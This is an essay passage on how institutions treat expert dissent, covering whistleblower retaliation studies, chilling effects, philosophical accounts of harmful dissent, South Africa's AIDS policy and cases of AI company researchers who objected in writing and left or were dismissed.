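Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a much higher figure in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They did not use a questionnaire, so there was no response rate. Employees had exposed about 17 percent of the frauds, more than the financial regulator had. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had been given significantly different responsibilities. Some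 reported having to move to another industry or another town.

There are good reasons why 82 percent is so much higher than one third. The cases all involved scandals big enough to reach the public record, and there were at most a few dozen whistleblowers. An accountant who persuades her company to correct its books before anyone outside notices would not appear in the data. The whistleblowers were also accusing their employers of fraud, which could end executives' careers or send them to prison, a threat that few technical memoranda pose.

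### How to measure a chilling effect

A chilling effect is silence among people who were not punished but saw others punished. It is hard to measure because people who hold back an objection leave no document to count. Researchers have tried three approaches.

The simplest way to find out whether punishment silences others is to ask people whether they censor themselves. In 2018, 20 percent of respondents at agencies that work on climate change said they had avoided the subject or the phrase "climate change" without being told to, and 18 percent said someone had asked them to omit the phrase, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science under President Trump* (2018). In 2022, 23 percent of respondents reported censoring themselves on politically contentious topics, although that question covered more subjects and the survey included fewer agencies.

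A second approach is to survey scientists after a political attack. In 2003 members of Congress questioned federal grants for research on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use, and a list of the scientists involved began to circulate. The sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed 82 of them for *The Chilling Effect* (2008). About half said they now removed controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Kempner surveyed the targets of the criticism, not bystanders, but her study shows that political criticism can change what scientists research even if they keep their jobs.

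The third approach is to count what people sign and note whether they give their names. Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts* reported that many American researchers were still speaking up about the cuts, but anonymously. A rise in anonymity is better evidence of fear than a fall in objections, because objections can also fall when staff have less to object to.

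People can also stay silent because they believe speaking up is useless. In a 2025 survey of New Zealand's public servants, 52 percent of those who had not reported bullying or harassment thought no one would act, and 48 percent feared retaliation, according to the Public Service Commission's *Bullying and harassment*. The Merit Systems Protection Board likewise found in 2010 that employees cared more about whether a report would lead to action than about what might happen to them. If the same is true of dissent, employees will still rarely speak up at an agency that stops punishing them but continues to ignore them.

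### When punishment backfires

Punishing a dissenter can also draw attention to what she wrote. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist, developed a model of this in *Justice Ignited* (2007). An attack backfires, he argued, if people see it as unjust and if information about it reaches an audience that cares. Powerful attackers therefore try to reduce outrage in five ways, and all of them have parallels in the cases described earlier:

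- They cover up the attack or its subject. General Groves had Szilard's petition reclassified.
- They devalue the target. An anonymous official called Jenna Norton of the NIH "a radical leftist".
- They reinterpret what happened. Norton's notice described her leave as non-disciplinary.
- They use official procedures that look fair. Oppenheimer got a hearing, but his lawyers could not see all the evidence.
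- They intimidate or reward people. Groves looked for grounds to prosecute Szilard.

Hansen's case met both of Martin's conditions. He was well known, he went to a newspaper, and readers could easily see why a press officer should not decide what a climate scientist may say. In March 2006, NASA issued new rules that let its scientists give their views to the media if they labelled them as personal. NASA's inspector general later confirmed that the press office had played down and misrepresented climate research. Hansen stayed at NASA until he retired in 2013.

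A chilling effect requires that colleagues hear about the punishment, believe they could be next and have something to lose, but nobody outside has to know. An employer can therefore frighten its staff with a reassignment that no journalist would notice. If the public does find out, punishment can spread the dissenters' message while silencing their colleagues. After the EPA put signers of the dissent letter on leave in July 2025, the letter gained hundreds of signatures, but Stand Up for Science no longer published the names. Kempner also found both reactions, with about one in ten of her respondents saying the controversy had made them more committed to their research.

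Martin's model helps explain why some attacks fail, but it is hard to test. Researchers hear about attacks that caused an outcry but seldom about those that succeeded quietly, so they cannot say how often punishment backfires.

### Famous cases and aggrieved respondents

The same problem affects what anyone can learn from well-known dissenters. Journalists are more likely to report a dismissal than a memorandum that a manager read and filed. Some databases have the same bias because they rely on news reports. *Attacks on Science Tracker Methodology* (Barbati-Dajches, Ellickson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists finds cases by having staff review news articles collected by software.

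Selective press coverage can make punishment for dissent look far more common than it is. Suppose that 1,000 experts dissent and their employers punish 50 of them. If the press reports half of the punished cases and one in 50 of the others, the public will hear of 25 punished dissenters and 19 unpunished ones. The punishment rate will appear to be 57 percent, when it is actually 5 percent. For the same reason, the news that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 cannot show how many of their colleagues objected and kept their jobs.

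Dissenters are also more likely to become famous if they turn out to be right. If the O-rings had held, Boisjoly's memorandum would probably never have become public.

Surveys can be biased in either direction. In an article about a survey of ecological researchers, The Wildlife Society noted that the people worst affected by recent policies may have been more likely to respond, while others may have stayed silent for fear of retaliation. *A Survey of Federal Scientists* (Larson and Connor, 2018) reports that some scientists told the survey team in 2018 that they needed official permission to answer. Officials at three agencies had also told some staff not to take part.

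The Union of Concerned Scientists' *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists. Here are Some Potential Reasons Why* listed fear among the possible reasons why the survey response rate had fallen below its usual 15 to 20 percent. Fear is unlikely to be the main reason, because the rate dropped again in 2022, when respondents reported less fear. It also fell at agencies included in both surveys, such as the Food and Drug Administration, where it went from 3.8 to 2.1 percent.

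With response rates this low, the headline percentages are weak evidence about the whole workforce. The 44 percent of EPA respondents who feared retaliation in 2018 were 191 people, out of 14,856 who could have answered. If everyone else had felt safe, the true figure would have been 1.3 percent. It was almost certainly higher, but the survey cannot show by how much, and Goldman and colleagues caution that their results are not representative. The Partnership for Public Service's *Data Dashboard* calls its weighted government-wide results representative, but weighting only corrects for characteristics the researchers know about, and they don't know how angry the non-respondents were.

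Some conclusions hold despite these problems. Even in the board's broad survey, about a third of identified whistleblowers perceived reprisal, which is common enough for a cautious employee to take seriously. Dismissal is much less common than the famous cases suggest. For the 2025 letters, where the number of people who signed openly is known, the EPA dismissed about 15 of roughly 160 named employees and the NIH dismissed none of its 92 named signers. Those letters were public and unusually prominent, so the rates may not apply to an internal memorandum. There is also good evidence that some scientists censor themselves without orders, and the Canadian results suggest that fear can persist after the rules improve. But nobody has reliably measured the average damage to a dissenter's career, or how many objections go unwritten because of what happened to someone else.

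The surveys and letters show large differences between agencies under the same president and nearly the same laws. An expert deciding whether to dissent in writing would therefore probably learn more from how her current managers treated the last person who objected than from any national average.

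## When is an institution right to reject expert dissent?

A dissenter can deserve a hearing and a secure job and still be wrong. Charles Camarda expected the new flight path to do little for the Artemis II heat shield, but the flight contradicted that prediction. An institution that gave in to every objection would cancel sound work and sometimes hurt the people it meant to protect.

Philosophers of science have long argued about when dissent helps and when it does harm. They mostly mean dissent from a scientific consensus, whereas the dissenters at NASA and the State Department opposed an official position. In South Africa around 2000, the president sided with a few scientists who rejected the consensus, so the scientists who defended it opposed official policy.

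### Why dissent is worth having

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe what they do. Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, thought criticism eliminates false theories, while Mill expected it to improve theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*. An official who follows Popper will ask whether an objection defeats the decision, and one who follows Mill will also ask whether part of the objection would improve it.

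Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, asked what a scientific community must do for criticism to work. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she set four conditions:

- Critics need recognised places to state their criticism.
- The community must respond to criticism and change its beliefs when the critics are right.
- Both sides must share some public standards for judging the argument.
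- Members must have equal intellectual authority, so that nobody wins an argument through rank or power.

These conditions describe how people behave towards one another, but Longino holds that a practice can be both social and rational. The easiest condition for institutions to meet is usually providing a place for criticism. The State Department's Dissent Channel guarantees that a message is delivered, but it doesn't require anyone to change a policy. Thiokol's managers outranked the engineers who disagreed with them. Critics also have a duty to respond to the replies they get.

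In *Consensus in Science*, Solomon (2001) pointed to many cases in which science advanced while scientists still disagreed, and concluded that consensus has no special connection with progress or truth. In *Social Empiricism*, she asked instead that each rival theory have some empirical success of its own. This standard suits research because two laboratories can pursue rival theories for years, but NASA had to choose whether to launch Challenger. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon accepts expert opinion as a valuable guide to decisions but warns against treating it as certain.

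### Manufactured doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described dissent that companies paid for. From the mid-1950s, American tobacco companies funded research and advocacy that questioned whether smoking caused lung cancer. Governments had a reason to put off regulation for as long as the question seemed open, so the companies did not need to win the argument. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway found the same method, and some of the same scientists, in later disputes, including the one over climate change.

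In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue that such campaigns also damage the science. Researchers lose time answering the same bad objections, and some become afraid to study a subject or to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allows. In 2005, for example, *The Wall Street Journal* publicised an attack on Michael Mann's reconstruction of past temperatures. Joe Barton, who chaired the House energy committee, then demanded that Mann disclose his funding sources, his computer code and a detailed history of his research. Mann wrote that answering took a great deal of time and required legal advice.

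Some evidence suggests that these attacks make scientists timid. Several studies found that the United Nations climate panel had underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and sea level rise, and Oreskes and Conway quote colleagues who preferred cautious estimates because these made them feel safer from attack. But the underestimates may also reflect scientists' ordinary habit of treating a false alarm as worse than a missed effect. Biddle and Leuschner agree that the question needs more research.

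### Can officials recognise harmful dissent?

Biddle and Leuschner base their test on inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the evidence we should require depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On Biddle and Leuschner's account, dissent harms science if it meets all of these conditions:

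- Wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research protects producers from false alarms at the public's expense.
- Errors in one direction mostly hurt producers, and errors in the other mostly hurt the public.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrates what it means to violate a standard. Ninety percent of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, while no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that was unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles, although toxicologists had advised choosing animals that respond to the type of substance under test.

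Roger Boisjoly's memorandum could not count as harmful on Biddle and Leuschner's account, because he wanted to protect astronauts at the expense of his employer's schedule, which is the reverse of what they describe.

In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the usual tests for harmful dissent fail in practice. Furman's review, also titled *The Fight against Doubt*, summarises their case as a dilemma in which any rule strict enough to exclude bad dissent also risks excluding dissent that science needs. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, accepts some of their objections and adds his own.

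| Proposed sign of harmful dissent | Problem |
|---|---|
| The dissenter has a financial interest | Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry |
| The dissenter acts in bad faith | Outsiders can rarely establish a scientist's motives, and sincere people also produce bad research |
| The dissenter lacks scientific credentials | Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, was a qualified molecular biologist |
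| The dissenter ignores criticism | Someone has to decide when a reply is good enough and the community can move on |
| The research violates accepted standards | The two sides often disagree about who violated them |
| The research favours producers over the public | Denying that HIV causes AIDS hurts the companies that make AIDS drugs |

The dispute between Mann and his critics shows the difficulty with standards, because each side could accuse the other of bad practice. Biddle and Leuschner accuse the critics of discarding a real warming pattern as if it were noise. But in 2006 a National Research Council panel agreed with the critics that one of Mann's statistical methods could bias the result, although it thought the effect on his main conclusion was small.

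Miller points out that these cases do not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never claimed that their conditions would catch every harmful dissent. He proposes replacing them with conditions under which dissent is inappropriate if people produce it or adopt it as policy through a politically illegitimate process, if it distributes the risks of error unfairly, or if its standards of evidence make one result nearly impossible to reach. An example of the last is a researcher's work on genetically modified corn. In one experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate the corn were dead after eight days. The researcher stopped the next experiment after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds.

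Miller's condition about evidence is the easiest to apply. The fairness condition is much harder, because the two sides may disagree about what is dangerous. People who denied that HIV causes AIDS believed that the drugs made patients ill, so they thought treatment put patients at unfair risk. Miller advises officials to rely on the side whose agreement is best explained by knowledge, and to look for varied evidence, shared background assumptions, and supporters with different interests and politics. The consensus on HIV passes this test easily, but an official who thinks drug companies or prejudice explain it will not apply the test as Miller would.

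De Melo-Martín and Intemann conclude that the public can tolerate a lot of bad dissent if it trusts mainstream scientists. An earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, calls targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". Leuschner's reply, *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, defends one form of targeting, which is revealing that someone manufactured the dissent. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since publishing who paid for a study helps readers judge it without silencing anyone.

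*On epistemically detrimental dissent* traces the harm from dissent to skewed research combined with effective public dissemination. If that is right, an internal memorandum is unlikely to cause such harm, because few people see it. Managers who want to reject a memorandum will generally do better to examine its argument than to ask whether its author is a legitimate dissenter.

### South Africa's AIDS policy

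In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki was under pressure to provide AZT, a drug that treats AIDS and reduces the risk that a pregnant woman will pass HIV to her baby. He said AZT was toxic and the government would not supply it, although researchers had tested both uses in randomised trials and regulators around the world had approved the drug. Mbeki then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and set up an expert panel that included scientists who shared his doubts.

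More than 5,000 scientists and doctors from over 80 countries responded with the Durban Declaration, released in July 2000 as an international AIDS conference opened in Durban, South Africa. They said that HIV causes AIDS and called the evidence "clear-cut", as Walgate reported in *5000 scientists tell President Mbeki "HIV causes AIDS"*. Times Higher Education described the declaration as an attack on the dissident members of Mbeki's panel.

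Jerry Coovadia, who helped convene the conference, presented it more gently. According to Health-e News' *Scientists re-affrim assertion that HIV causes AIDS* (2000), he said that the drafters had used the "least offensive language" possible and were not attacking Mbeki. He also said that 160 South Africans had signed, including most of the country's HIV scientists. Any signatories who worked for or advised the government were dissenting from its position.

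The government did not give way. It restricted the use of nevirapine, another drug that protects babies, although the manufacturer had offered it free for five years. It also blocked a grant from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to the province of KwaZulu-Natal for more than a year, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South African AIDS policy tied to 330000 lives lost* (2008). A lawsuit had more effect than the declaration. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift its restrictions on nevirapine, and a national programme for mothers began the following year.

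*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) calculated the effect of the delay. For each year, it multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who could have received treatment and the share who did.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated | Could have been treated | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
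| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

They assumed that treatment would have given each patient an average of 6.7 more years of life, or about 2.2 million years in all. For babies, they used 60,000 infections a year and a trial in which nevirapine cut transmission by 47 percent. They estimated that about 35,500 infections were avoidable, with roughly 45 years of life lost for each. The combined loss was at least 3.8 million years.

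The estimate depends mostly on what share of patients South Africa could have treated. Chigwedere and colleagues considered 50 percent by 2005 cautious, because Botswana had reached 85 percent and Namibia 71 percent. The number of lives lost falls to 226,800 with a maximum of 40 percent and rises to 503,300 with 70 percent. Chigwedere and colleagues also report 240,000 lives lost if there were actually about 50,000 fewer deaths a year, though their formula would then give about 279,000.

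South Africa had more than 45 million people, while Botswana and Namibia each had around two million, so even a willing South African government might have expanded treatment more slowly than they did. But if it could have treated only half the assumed share of patients each year, the same formula would still give nearly 100,000 lives lost. Chigwedere and colleagues also answer the objection that treatment cost too much by pointing out that the government had turned away free drugs and obstructed a $72 million grant.

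Mbeki could have listened to the dissidents without doing this damage. His mistake was to change policy before they had evidence to match the randomised trials. He also treated withholding the drugs as the cautious choice, even though patients without them were dying. De Melo-Martín and Intemann blame mistrust, because Mbeki suspected mainstream scientists of at least implicit racism. That helps explain why 5,000 signatures did not persuade him, since more signatures from people he distrusted gave him no new reason to believe them.

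### When acting on a warning pays

An official usually has to decide whether to accept a dissent before knowing who is right. Suppose an agency receives 100 written dissents a year, of which 5 are right. Its review upholds 80 percent of the correct ones, or 4, and 10 percent of the other 95, or 9.5 on average. About 30 percent of the 13.5 dissents it upholds are therefore right.

Let C be the cost of halting work because of one dissent, and H the harm the agency averts if the dissent is right. Acting on every dissent costs 13.5C and averts 4H, so the harm averted outweighs the cost when H is greater than about 3.4C.

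With the same review, the answer changes sharply with the base rate, which is the share of dissents that are right to begin with.

| Correct dissents per 100 | Flagged | Flagged and right | Acting on every flag pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 13.4C |
| 5 | 13.5 | 4 | 3.4C |
| 20 | 24 | 16 | 1.5C |
| 50 | 45 | 40 | 1.1C |

No agency is known to have measured its base rate of correct dissent, and famous cases make the rate look higher than it is. People who manufacture doubt can lower it by filing baseless objections. If they add 400 to the original 100 dissents, the review still catches 4 correct ones but now flags 53.5 in all, and the threshold rises from 3.4C to 13.4C. The reviewers also have five times as much to read. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, counts wasted resources among the main harms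 of bad dissent.

The harm a correct dissent would avert (H), relative to the cost of halting work (C), matters just as much. If 5 dissents in 100 are correct, acting on every dissent its review flags loses the agency 5.5C a year when H is twice C, and gains it 26.5C when H is ten times C. When H is a hundred times C, the agency should also act on the 86.5 dissents its review rejected. Only 1 of them is correct, but halting work for all of them would cost 86.5C and avert harm worth 100C.

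No agency could stop work 100 times a year, so when the possible harm is very large, it needs a better review or a less drastic response. Columbia's engineers asked for photographs, which would have cost far less than cancelling a mission. The calculation also assumes that halting is safe. In South Africa, the government halted a treatment, so C had to be measured in lives lost.

### Rejecting, restricting and punishing

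An institution may have good grounds to reject an argument but none to keep it secret or punish its author. Officials often treat rejection, secrecy and punishment as one decision, but each needs its own justification.

An institution may reject an argument because the evidence is too weak for the stakes, without having to show that the author was dishonest. But someone competent should read the argument and answer it. The scientific panel of 1945 did not answer the Franck committee's main point. A dissent can also be published and still be rejected, as the Great Barrington Declaration was when epidemiologists rebutted it.

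*Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends that expert bodies publish minority reports, as US Supreme Court justices publish dissenting opinions. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* proposes reviving an old plan for a "science court", in which rival experts would cross-examine each other in public. Under the original plan, scientist-judges would then have given an advisory verdict on the technical points. Either reform would make a bad rejection easier to spot, but it would not have forced Mbeki to change his mind. He had already brought rival experts together on his own panel.

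An institution can justify restricting disclosure of a dissent only if the document contains a specific fact that would do harm if outsiders learned it, such as a weapon's design or a patient's identity. An opinion about policy does not qualify. A fair test is whether officials would remove the same fact from a document that supported them. By this test, the army censors could perhaps have defended their technical cuts to the Franck Report, but not their political ones. A restriction should also end once the secret is out, and it does not justify keeping the document from a president or anyone else with authority to read it.

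Punishing dissenters requires the strongest justification, and it is not enough that they were wrong. An employer can reasonably discipline someone who invents data, knowingly makes false statements, reveals a real secret or refuses to carry out a lawful decision. The employer should be able to prove the misconduct without relying on the disagreement, and show that it would have punished a supporter of the policy equally. The EPA's dismissal notice fails this test because it cited the content of the letter.

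An employer might argue that punishing mistaken dissenters would discourage frivolous objections and so raise the base rate, but it could also silence dissenters who are right. In the example above, deterring all 95 mistaken dissenters would save 9.5C a year, apart from the reviewers' time. If H is twenty times C, silencing just one of the 5 who are right would lose 15.2C on average. Employers cannot deter only the mistaken dissenters, because a dissenter rarely knows in advance whether she is right. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger the night before Challenger's launch, and a rule that punished mistakes would have given him a good reason to say nothing.

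## How have AI companies treated individual researchers who disagreed in writing?

The EPA will have to defend its dismissals before an appeals board. Private employers in the United States can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so they usually don't have to defend their decisions in this way. When a researcher leaves an AI company after a written disagreement, the public usually has to weigh a short company statement against the researcher's account.

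### Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harm that the company's technology might do. In 2020 they wrote a paper about large language models with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Such models learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and Google already used them in its search engine.

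*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit. It also said that text from the internet over-represented some groups and contained abuse, and that the collections had become too big for anyone to document properly. The models produced fluent sentences without understanding them, and readers could easily mistake these for the words of someone who meant them. The paper recommended considering these problems before starting a project and selecting training text carefully.

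"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was indirect dissent at most, since it criticised a whole field and Google had made no formal finding that the benefits of larger models outweighed the drawbacks. In November 2020 a Google vice-president told Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru replied that she would remove her name if the company told her who had reviewed the paper and agreed on a fair procedure for future ones. Otherwise, she wrote, she would settle on a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women at Google's AI research division and their allies, describing the demand and advising colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, they had no effect.

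On 2 December Google refused Gebru's conditions and said it was accepting her resignation immediately. It also said parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Google's claim that Timnit Gebru resigned has some basis, because she had offered to leave if it refused her conditions. But she had proposed to discuss the date, and Google instead chose an earlier one itself, citing an email she had sent to colleagues. At the very least, Google punished her for that email by cutting short her remaining time there, which is suppression whether she resigned or was fired.

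Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the company rejected the paper because reviewers had received it a day before the conference deadline instead of two weeks, and because it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that reviewers often cleared papers at a day's notice. Dean's second complaint may have been fair, but authors normally deal with missing references by adding them. The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021, with Mitchell listed under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

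Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and had used a script to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, accusing her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Copying files like this would break most employers' rules, so the accusation could be true and still be a pretext for dismissing her. Judging whether it was a pretext would require knowing how Google treated other employees who copied similar files, which Google has not published.

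Google changed some of its procedures. Reuters had reported in December 2020 that the company now required authors to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff about "sensitive topics", and that reviewers had told some authors to strike a positive tone. After the two women left, research managers promised staff a clearer review process, and Dean announced new rules for handling sensitive departures. These changes dealt with how Google treated researchers, not with the paper's main subject, and the company went on building larger language models.

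### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memorandum

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK, which relied on a report by The Information, could not establish what they were accused of leaking (*OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team, which researched how to keep AI systems much more capable than people under human control.

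In an interview that June, he said he had written an internal memorandum arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and a few senior managers, then sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He said this angered the company's leaders and that a personnel official gave him a warning. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he said, someone told him the memorandum was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

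The alleged leak involved a different document, which contained ideas about the safety measures OpenAI would need in future. Aschenbrenner said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material, and that colleagues commonly did the same. OpenAI objected to a passage about its planning timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The company told *The New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

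The two accounts conflict on why he was dismissed, but they agree that he raised the concerns and, broadly, that the company objected to something he had shared. If the conversation he described took place, OpenAI treated the memorandum as an aggravating factor, which is consistent with either explanation. Izmailov's case slightly supports the company's account. OpenAI dismissed him too, though he isn't known to have written any dissent, so it may simply have been punishing leaks that month.

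Aschenbrenner's memorandum reached the board, so OpenAI did not suppress it as Groves's office had suppressed Szilard's petition. Two months after the dismissal, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, as a director. No one has shown that the memorandum prompted the appointment, though he was an obvious choice for a board worried about foreign spies. Shortly before the appointment, Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton found the paper more useful than the vaguer warnings of other former staff.

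### Jan Leike's reasons for leaving

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years.

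Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. But OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Later that month, it set up a safety and security committee of directors that included Altman. The committee might have improved decisions, but it was no substitute for computing power, so OpenAI seems to have accepted Leike's main complaint in name only.

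Platformer described a similar sequence at Meta, Google and Twitter: executives lose interest in a safety team, some of its members speak out, and the company disbands the team while declaring its work to be everyone's responsibility. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded another such group, its seven-person mission alignment team, in February 2026. The team's leader said the research was wrapping up, so that case may not have involved disagreement.

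Leike's criticism did little damage to his career. Anthropic, a rival company whose founders had left OpenAI in 2021, hired him within two weeks to do similar work. Few of the government scientists described earlier could have replaced a lost job so easily.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement that would have forbidden him to criticise the company. He refused, although he risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned.

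Young technology companies pay employees partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's, after a set period of work. OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel vested equity if a departing employee refused to sign an exit agreement. The agreement forbade people to mention that it existed. When the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power, some of them signed by Altman.

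Within a week OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI had acted on the criticism, and this was the clearest policy change in any of these cases. Kokotajlo's refusal helped bring it about, but so did leaked documents and bad publicity. Fixing the agreements was also a much smaller concession for OpenAI than slowing its research would have been.

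Researchers may be free to criticise an employer but not to reveal what it does. In June 2024, Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter and told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. His one specific complaint, Platformer noted, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The letter's signers said that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. That is plausible, but people with no better evidence might say the same, so readers could not tell how serious any undisclosed problems were. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, and it set up a hotline for anonymous concerns.

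### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes on 9 February 2026. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and said he planned to study poetry. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not ask Anthropic to reverse any specific decision. The company had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment when the article appeared.

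Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in *The New York Times*, objecting to the company's introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", much as she thought it had at Facebook. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and not let them influence the chatbot's answers. Both could be right, because OpenAI was describing its initial policy and Hitzig was predicting what would happen to it under financial pressure. Her objection was to a specific decision, and there is no sign that OpenAI reconsidered it.

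The same week, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denied. Tech Brew noted that she had opposed a planned "adult" mode for ChatGPT and questioned its safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI denied that her objections played any part in the dismissal. The timing is suggestive, but discrimination would be a serious reason to dismiss someone, and the public has no evidence with which to judge the allegation.

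### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on huge amounts of data. He spent about three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he told his managers at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work would make him "complicit in the race". He resigned on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X.

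An Anthropic researcher who resigned wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to reach it first because their rivals would be less careful. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stressed that he did not call it fake. He did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

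In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. Because he was not reporting a broken rule, his statement was dissent rather than whistleblowing in the usual sense. It is also hard to test, because it was mainly about how competition would later affect the company.

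Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he called them "blood money" at Stanford University in November and said he liked money, then promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations after his remarks drew ridicule. The shares gave him an interest in OpenAI's success, but he had attacked OpenAI too, so they do little to explain his criticism.

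Two Anthropic researchers supported parts of his statement while employed there. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He stressed that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people were more concerned, and that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept building. No penalty against either man is publicly known.

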